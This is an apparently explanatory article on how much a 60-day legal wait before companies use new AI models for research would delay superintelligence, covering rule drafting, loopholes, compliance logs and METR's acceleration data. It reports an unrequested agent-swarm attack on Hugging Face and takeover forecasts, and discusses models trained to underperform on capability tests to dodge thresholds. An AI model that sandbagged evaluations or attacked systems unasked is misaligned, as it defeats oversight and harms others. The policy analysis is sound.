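# Estimating how much a 60-day AI waiting period would delay superintelligence

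## The proposed waiting period and the 126-day estimate

In AI policy, a waiting period is a fixed time after a company finishes training a new AI model during which the company may not use that model to improve future ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Two days later, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days. ASI is an AI far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive work.

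To see where such a number could come from, it helps to begin with how AI companies now use their own models.

### How AI models help to build their successors

AI research, often called AI R&D, is the work of making better AI models. It takes experiments, a great deal of code, large collections of data and long training runs on many thousands of chips. Humans used to do nearly all of this work. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the four years to June 2026, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

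The best models therefore help to make the next ones, which are better and so help more. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. It depends on frontier models, meaning models at or beyond the best capabilities reached so far, because a weaker model gives researchers little that they did not already have.

Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. In the mild form Amodei describes in the November essay, Anthropic and other companies have for years used models to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. In the most extreme form, which he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor on its own, and the successor would build another, with no human taking part or even understanding the process. Amodei thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it happen.

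People who forecast AI progress describe the strength of the loop with a speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it. A speed-up of 1 means the help makes no difference. At a speed-up of 3, four calendar months bring as much progress as a year of unaided work. The speed-up is easy to confuse with coding uplift, a narrower quantity that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as how much faster AI makes the software engineers at the leading companies. An engineer who writes code five times faster does not produce better models five times faster if experiments still have to wait for the same chips.

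The worry about the loop is mostly about calendar time. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour, finding out why it misbehaved, and getting a regulator or an outside evaluator to look at the results take days or weeks, and these steps do not automatically get faster when research does. If new models arrive every few months and then every few weeks, each generation may be helping to design the next before anyone has finished checking it. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He wrote that this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

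Amodei's second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Forecasts of the time left before superintelligence have shortened. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, put about a year, with wide error margins, between an AI that could do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer and superintelligence. They set the first milestone in March 2027. By November 2026 Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thought early 2028 might be the median date for superintelligence if nobody intervened, with AI greatly accelerating AI research during 2027.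 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that same month that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wanted a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and security were in a much better state. Mowshowitz's survey of reactions also includes plenty of sceptics. But anyone who takes the short forecasts seriously has a reason to care about a rule that gains even a few months.

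### From the September essay to the speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing AI development without stopping it. He had seen little value in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models are worth studying, so extra time would now be useful. If slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to work on alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Others think it would take far longer, but readers could compare the delay from his next proposals with his estimate of a year or two.

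The September plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where there were legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

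The November sequel is an outline for American legislation. Amodei still holds that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get there first. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists the principles he wants a law to follow. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is some way to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the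 industry.

The waiting period belongs to the fourth. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reprints the passage, in which Amodei looks for "a principled way to draw a line" between the mundane uses of AI in research and the full, unsupervised loop. He suggests a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", which a qualified agency could "increase … substantially". During the wait, the company could not use that model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models.

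Suppose a company does its research with model A and finishes training a much better model B on 1 March. Without a waiting period, its researchers could use B that day. Under a 60-day wait, they would keep using A until 30 April, so they would start using B to develop model C two months later. The same delay would occur when C is ready. Amodei, whom Gould and Bostock quote, compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Operators lower control rods into a nuclear reactor to absorb neutrons and keep the chain reaction steady.

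The restriction in Amodei's passage is narrow. During the wait, the company could not use its newest model for capabilities research, but it could use that model for safety research. It could also continue capabilities research without the new model and train further models.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, had already written about such rules, calling them deployment lags. One version it floated was much stricter, allowing only AIs at least nine months old to conduct or assist AI research. On 11 November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggested a minimum wait that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Companies would register each version of a model with an auditor to start the waiting period.

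No such law exists, and it is uncertain whether one will pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Stanton quotes one professor of public affairs who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Stanton reports that Amodei wants the rule to be compulsory because he thinks a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes with approval his view that states should be free to go further in most areas. So 60 days is the low end of an initial proposal, which an agency could raise later and a state might be able to exceed.

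### Anthropic's own 14 days

Anthropic has meanwhile voluntarily adopted a shorter wait for itself. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a "first small step". The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants the law to impose.

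Anthropic's second commitment, which is easy to confuse with the first, is to delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the delay could grow if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, and that more than 100 employees are moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the meantime. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him as saying that "a six-week delay is very substantial". However, it is a one-time delay to one training run, and Anthropic's AI research continues during it, whereas the 14-day wait would apply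 to every new frontier model.

### The 126 days

Gould and Bostock tested both waits in the AI Futures Project's most recent takeoff model, a set of equations that projects how AI progress feeds back into the speed of AI research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They say these delays are modest because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The 126-day delay is about twice as long as the wait itself but much shorter than the year or two Amodei had spoken of, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his pacing proposals in their current form would not gain that much time.

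Simple multiplication gives a much bigger number. In a blog post, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, and that no progress would happen during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether and finds the 14-day offer close to absurd, meant this as a generous estimate, since six generations may be far too many. On the same assumptions, 60-day waits would gain 360 days, nearly the year that Amodei hoped for.

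Häggström's endpoint is loss of control and Gould and Bostock's is superintelligence, so the two estimates measure slightly different things. But the gap between 84 days and 37 is large, and Häggström's assumption that research stops during the wait, which it does not, raises his figure. How much progress a company loses by working with its previous model depends on how much better the new one is and how much of the research AI is doing by then, so it can't be worked out just by counting the waits.

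### What an estimate has to go through

Making or checking such an estimate takes roughly seven steps, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the final result.

1. State the rule. The number of days is only part of it. As annawang points out, someone also has to decide what the wait blocks and when the clock starts, which could be at the end of training or at some earlier version of the model.
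2. Fix the endpoint and the starting point. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The rule is the same in both cases, and only the milestone differs. The starting point is the speed-up that AI already gives to AI research today.
3. Choose a takeoff model, which supplies the link between better AI and faster research.
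4. Calculate the delay. This takes two forecasts, one with the rule and one without it. The forecast without the rule is the baseline, and the delay is the difference between the two dates.
5. Change the assumptions and see which of them move the answer. A company might respond to the rule by training models on a different schedule, for instance.
6. Put other rules through the same calculation, such as a cap on the computing power that a company may spend on improving capabilities. Four months may look poor or respectable depending on what else is on offer.
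7. Judge what the delay is worth. That depends on what people would do with the time, and no takeoff model contains the answer.

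## Stating the rule precisely enough to calculate with

Twelve days before Amodei's November essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing AI had become a popular idea although "no one knows what that means". Amodei's clause is clearer than most proposals because it contains a number. But two forecasters who both assume a 60-day wait can estimate very different delays to superintelligence, and one may estimate no delay at all, depending on how they interpret the rest of the clause.

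A takeoff model needs the rule expressed as a lag. On any given date, the rule determines which model a company's researchers may use to improve the next one, and the lag is how far that model is behind the company's newest. Gould and Bostock take a simple reading, in which the wait starts once training ends. A real law could produce an average lag well under 60 days, and most of the choices in drafting it shorten the lag.

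### A worked specification

The design that annawang posted in November is detailed enough to calculate with. While a company trains a model, it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Under the design, the company sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. If anyone changes the weights, the hash changes too, so the auditor can later check that the model in use matches the hash on file without holding a copy of the model.

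For X calendar days after the filing, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may still train the checkpoint, because further training of a checkpoint's own weights does not count as use under this design.

The rule covers a whole model family as soon as any checkpoint in it, from any stage of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level excludes the many weak and harmless models. A company that declares a family exempt and later finds that it is covered faces a penalty, which annawang does not specify. In an emergency, the auditor can allow the early release of one named checkpoint to deal with one incident, such as when the developer needs a newly repaired model to stop a harmful one. The body that sets the rule then confirms or revokes the permission. This exception should hardly affect the delay as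 long as emergencies are rare and the company uses the checkpoint only for the incident.

X may change over time. annawang expects that it may have to rise from 10 days, because some problems of stronger models, such as those that appear in swarms of agents or over very long tasks, take longer to find. Anthropic's own 14 days could grow too, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anyone calculating with a rising wait needs a schedule for it. Research runs faster later on, so each day of waiting then holds back more progress, and a wait that climbs from 10 days to 90 is not equivalent to a constant 50 days. A law could also end the wait when the company meets some condition instead of on a fixed date, and the length of the wait would then have to be forecast too.

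### When the clock starts

Suppose the last stage of training a model runs from 1 March to 10 April, and the wait is 60 days.

If the clock starts at the first checkpoint, on 1 March, the wait ends on 30 April, 20 days after the model is finished, so the company loses 20 days of use. If the clock starts at the final checkpoint, the researchers can't use any version until 9 June and lose the full 60 days. The loss falls in between if the company files each checkpoint separately, as in annawang's design. The final version still becomes available on 9 June, but a checkpoint filed on 20 March becomes available on 19 May. If that checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model, the company effectively loses about 40 days.

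Starting the waiting period at the final checkpoint therefore gives the longest delay, but somebody has to decide which checkpoint is final, because companies often keep adjusting a model after they start using it. If every small fix restarted the waiting period, the model might never become available. But a company could declare a half-trained model final and improve it during the wait if fixes never restarted the period. Starting the period at filing avoids having to decide which checkpoint is final, because each version has its own filing date.

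A compromise that annawang also lists is to start the clock at any checkpoint similar enough to the one the company deploys. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gives a precedent for testing checkpoints, quoting a technical report in which outside testers had several weeks with a February 2024 checkpoint of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The looser the standard of similarity, the earlier the clock can start and the shorter the delay.

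An estimate should count only the days that the rule adds. Suppose a company already tests each model for two weeks before its researchers may use it, and can do that testing during the wait. A 60-day rule then adds 46 days, and a 14-day rule adds none. Two weeks isn't unusually long for testing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in the same survey of testing times, at least 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks.

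### Which models have to wait

Amodei's clause applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", but he doesn't give an amount, and the phrase leaves unclear what the company should compare the model with. The choice of comparison can matter more than the amount.

AI companies improve their models in small steps as well as large jumps. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a chart by the evaluation organisation METR that plots successive internal snapshots of Anthropic's models between late February and late September 2026, dated by when most employees could use them. A rule that catches one large jump may miss several small steps that add up to the same improvement.

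Suppose the law defines "significantly greater" as three points on some capability index, and a company takes a new snapshot every month that is one point better than the last. If the law compares each snapshot with the one before it, the difference is always one point, so the company's models improve by twelve points in a year without any snapshot having to wait.

Comparing each snapshot with the last model that completed a wait works better. If that model dates from December, the January and February snapshots need no wait, but the March snapshot is three points ahead and has to wait until 30 April. A smaller loophole remains, because the March snapshot becomes the new baseline once it completes its wait. The April snapshot is only one point above it and the May snapshot only two, so if the law applies to each snapshot separately, researchers can use both immediately. The wait applies again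 to the June snapshot.

Family coverage closes this gap. Once the March snapshot brings its family under the rule, every snapshot in the family has to wait its own 60 days, including, on a strict reading, the February snapshot, which researchers would have to stop using until early April. The table shows roughly how many months researchers would be behind the newest snapshot in each case.

| Month | Compare with the previous snapshot | Compare with the last model to complete a wait, each snapshot separately | Same comparison, whole family covered |
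|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| April | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| May | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| June | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| July | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| August | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The same 60-day wait and three-point threshold can therefore produce an average lag of two months, one month or zero. The result under family coverage still depends on what counts as a family, because a company that could call every snapshot a new family would get the result in the middle column.

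Published forecasts mostly avoid this problem through their assumptions. Lifland assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, which corresponds to the right-hand column. He calls this assumption generous, and both parts of it are, because a law is unlikely to be in force by then and Amodei's wording would exempt small improvements. The delays he calculates are therefore closer to what a well-drafted rule could achieve than to what Amodei's sentence would achieve as written.

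Any threshold also gives companies a reason to make their models look weak. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests measuring capability with a score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and including some private tests so companies can't prepare for them. A company might still train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks to see what it can really do, and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs of such training.

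A law could avoid the word "significantly" by fixing the lag directly. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) gives two ways to do this. A company may use only models that are at least X months old, or only models no more capable than those it had X months ago. A company couldn't escape either version by improving its models in small steps. Under the capability version, though, it could train a new model that is only as good as the old one but much cheaper to run, and then run many more copies. The age version would make it wait to use that model too, so it should give a somewhat longer delay.

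### What the rule blocks

A wait before public release would do little to slow AI research, because companies use their best models internally first. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless developers also delay development and internal use.

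Amodei's rule would block capabilities research with the new model. annawang would block all internal deployment, which Apollo Research defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. That ban would cover the company's lawyers and accountants as well as its researchers. Keeping the model from accountants doesn't delay superintelligence, but a broad ban is harder to evade because the auditor only has to find out whether somebody used the model outside the safety tests, not why. The drawback is that safety researchers, too, could use the new model only for testing.

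The strictest option is to stop the company from training its next checkpoint during the wait. This should lengthen the delay, but annawang decided against it for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each submission stopped their training. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the wait. The company could apply these unused improvements, known as an algorithmic overhang, all at once when training resumed, and so recover part of the lost time.

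Lifland's projection for Anthropic's postponed training run is consistent with this. He estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A law that stopped training during every wait would cause a longer delay than this single postponement.

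### Research that passes as safety work

Amodei's rule lets safety researchers use the new model, but much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more capable. If a researcher uses the new model to write training examples that teach its successor to follow instructions more faithfully, the successor will be easier to control and also more useful for writing code. An engineer who uses the new model to rewrite the company's training software for security may also make it run faster.

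How much capabilities progress the rule would still allow depends on whether the law defines the restricted work by its purpose or by its effects. Anthropic's 14-day commitment, which Häggström quotes, covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". A company could comply in good faith and still improve its next model considerably through work meant as safety research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a much wider definition for a different rule, a limit on computing power. They count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That definition would allow little capabilities progress, but it would also delay a good deal of real safety work.

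The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. To avoid this, it suggests allowing safety research only on a set share of the company's computing power and requiring the company to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used that computing power for capabilities research would then be funding work that also benefits its competitors.

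When the same group modelled a rule that reserved 25% of a company's computing power for safety research, it assumed that this work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% for capabilities research, a fifth of the amount reserved. That is a guess about a different rule, but it gives a rough starting point for estimating the leak. A forecaster can let a fifth of the new model's benefit through during the wait and see how much the delay shrinks.

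### Which companies the rule binds

A waiting period that binds only the leading company may delay the first superintelligence anywhere by less than it delays that company, because a rival outside the rule could get there first. Suppose the rule delays the leading company by *d*, and the fastest unbound rival would arrive *g* after the date the leading company would have arrived without the rule. The first superintelligence is then delayed by the smaller of the two, min(*d*, *g*). If Anthropic delayed itself by 37 days and an unbound rival were a week behind, the first superintelligence would arrive a week later than it would have without the rule.

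A federal law would bind all the American frontier companies but not the Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. A delay of 126 days is just over four months, so at the low end of that estimate, a Chinese company would reach superintelligence at about the same time as the delayed American one. In that case, a longer wait would not delay superintelligence any further in this simple picture.

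This picture is too simple because the gap depends partly on the rule. Much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If American companies advance more slowly, Chinese companies have less to learn from. The group estimates that if American companies stopped completely, China would take about a year to catch up.

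Research by outside firms creates another loophole. A company could release its new model to customers on the first day of the wait, then buy training data that one of them produces with it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would even make public release during the wait compulsory. For rules that limit computing power, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their customers' data. A waiting period would need similar commitments, as well as a rule on whether one frontier company may use another's newly released model in its own research.

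### Checking compliance from computing logs

An auditor can't watch every researcher, but frontier models run on large numbers of chips, and companies can record what the chips do. Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of all the computing power it uses, measured in hours of chip time. They designed the database mainly to enforce limits on computing power, but also discuss using it to verify deployment lags.

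Each time employees or internal agents run a model, the log would record which model it was, who used it, when, and how much text it processed. The log would usually include a transcript and would list any AI research jobs the model started. The entry for a research job would contain the code and data and identify the agent that launched it. To check compliance with a waiting period, an auditor could find every internal use of a model in the 60 days after the company filed the model's hash, then follow the links to see what the work led to. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish summaries, perhaps every two weeks, describing about 30 randomly chosen projects that the companies had classified as something other than capabilities research.

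Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand a company determined to cheat. They worry most about work on outside computers that never appears in the log and about capabilities research labeled as something else. They also want the disclosures to carry real legal liability, because executives could lie or employees could conspire without the leadership knowing. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat.

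An error of 6% matters less under a limit on computing power than under a waiting period. If a company may spend 20% of its computing power on capabilities research and actually spends 26%, progress is somewhat faster than the law intended. Under a waiting period, the same error could have a larger effect because the newest model's help isn't proportional to the chip time it uses. A researcher could describe ten possible experiments to it, ask which one to run, and then run that experiment with the old model's help. The conversation would use a negligible share of the company's computing power, and the auditor would have to find it among millions of others.

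## Choosing the endpoint and measuring how fast AI research runs today

Estimating the delay requires defining the endpoint the same way in the forecast with the waiting period and in the baseline forecast without it. Forecasters' baselines differ by years, largely because they disagree about how much AI already speeds up AI research.

### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, whose takeoff model Gould and Bostock used, tracks several milestones on the way to superintelligence. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company, if it had to choose, would lay off all its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for software engineering.

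Automating AI research takes research taste as well as coding ability. Research taste is the skill of deciding which experiments deserve the available chips and judging from the results whether an idea is worth pursuing. A company with an Automated Coder may still depend on humans for it, but no longer does once it has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly at the point where a company would choose a staff of only automated researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

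A SAR could be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at other work, such as drafting contracts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate white-collar work in general. To count as ASI, a system has to be far better than those experts.

A rule that slows research usually delays later milestones more than earlier ones, as in Lifland's estimates for SAR and TED-AI. An estimate also needs a definition of when a milestone is reached. Suppose a company finishes training the first SAR on 1 June but has to wait 60 days before using it for research, so the SAR can't help improve the next model until 31 July. This last wait adds 60 days to the delay if the milestone is a company's research actually running on SARs, but nothing if the milestone is the existence of a SAR. Under either definition, it delays everything after SAR.

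The baseline should be a forecast that assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, as Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts do. Adding the delay to a forecast that already allowed for new regulation would count part of the delay twice. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait raises the same problem on a small scale. Gould and Bostock measured a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait, both against a future with no wait at all. If the leading company would have kept a 14-day wait anyway, a 60-day law would add only the 89-day difference.

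### The November forecasts and some slower ones

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the Project's forecasters, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. These forecasts draw on several methods, which give rather different dates for SAR.

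| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| The Project's takeoff model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each capability point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do | Late 2027 |
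| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The February date is somewhat suspect because it is the median of a small and unusual subset of the model's runs. The authors kept only runs in which AI is making progress 1.7 times faster in November 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November. In the runs they kept, AI's research taste typically already matched a median human researcher's in September. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, SAR arrived later, because the remaining runs had slower growth. They have not settled why the model had given the November speed-up such a low probability.

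These dates are for SAR, and superintelligence comes later. In a simple model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues also consulted, superintelligence is about a year away if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips. That is close to Jurkovic's median of early 2028.

Some forecasts are slower, including one from the same group. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, determined action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, but its 2030 date is the one to use as a baseline because 2040 already includes the slowdown.

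In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, forecast still slower progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt gave a median of four years to an Automated Coder and five years to AI that matches humans at AI research, or roughly 2030 and 2031. Greenblatt's best guess at the time was that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as productive. If AI were instead already making them four times as productive, Greenblatt estimated that overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast and the medians would fall to about 1.3 and 2.5 years. A different belief about the present speed-up would therefore have halved Greenblatt's median time to AI that matches humans at AI research.

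The Project's view of its own earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has swung in a similar way. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In November, they and their colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The first comparison covers many kinds of progress and the second only the acceleration due to AI, but the largest reason for the change of mind was a single assessment of one company.

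### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates what AI models can do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though the companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, and METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

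A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on the METR study from 12 August to 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, performance data for released and unreleased models, and data on staffing and training computing power (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

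The analysis had to establish whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason. For the first question, it relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the tests in the index have clear goals and checkable answers. A METR chart, reprinted by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows the index rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

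That interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how one builds the index. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Using unreleased models raises it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who sees only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The internal models make that argument hard to sustain.

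METR then used everything it had seen to estimate that, in October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It was less sure about messier work with no clear right answer. It also noted that the estimate could be too high because Anthropic may have tuned its models too closely to the benchmarks, and because the company's earlier progress was comparatively slow, which makes any later pace look faster.

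METR had no decisive evidence about the cause, but it concluded that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, some put the speed-up from AI as high as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. It also observed that AI systems had yet to carry out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

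Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public material, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster, which is plausible, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But readers mostly have to trust METR on why it guessed 80% rather than 40%.

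Anthropic's own statements are compatible with METR's estimate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

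### How twice the pace becomes a speed-up of 1.7

A takeoff model should count only the acceleration that comes from AI, because only that part grows as AI improves. Lifland and colleagues calculate an AI speed-up of 1.7 from METR's figures, which are that the pace has doubled and that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

The figure makes sense if the causes of the acceleration multiply. If AI makes progress *a* times faster and everything else makes it *b* times faster, then *a* × *b* = 2. AI's 80% share is then measured on a logarithmic scale, so *a* = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and *b* = 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. Taking 80% of the extra speed instead would give 1.8, a small difference compared with METR's own range. With AI's share held at 80%, a total acceleration of 1.3 gives an AI speed-up of about 1.2, and a total of 3 gives about 2.4.

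A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress requires a much bigger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra explains why, using the example of a doubling in overall progress. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need chips. If labour and experiments matter equally and experiments don't speed up, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3 times for methods, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months of it, the labour speed-up needed today might be about 10 times.

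Greenblatt's conversion is less demanding, with four times the labour giving 1.75 times the progress. The gap between 4 and 10 shows how imprecise these conversions are. Even so, using a staff survey figure as a takeoff model's input for the speed-up of overall progress will produce a date that is far too early.

METR has also begun to measure experimentally how much AI speeds up labour. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This is close to the comparison needed for a waiting period, because it compares a newer model with an older one rather than with no AI. However, the pilot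 covers a single coding task with a clear score and provides little evidence about research taste.

### Tadepalli's objection

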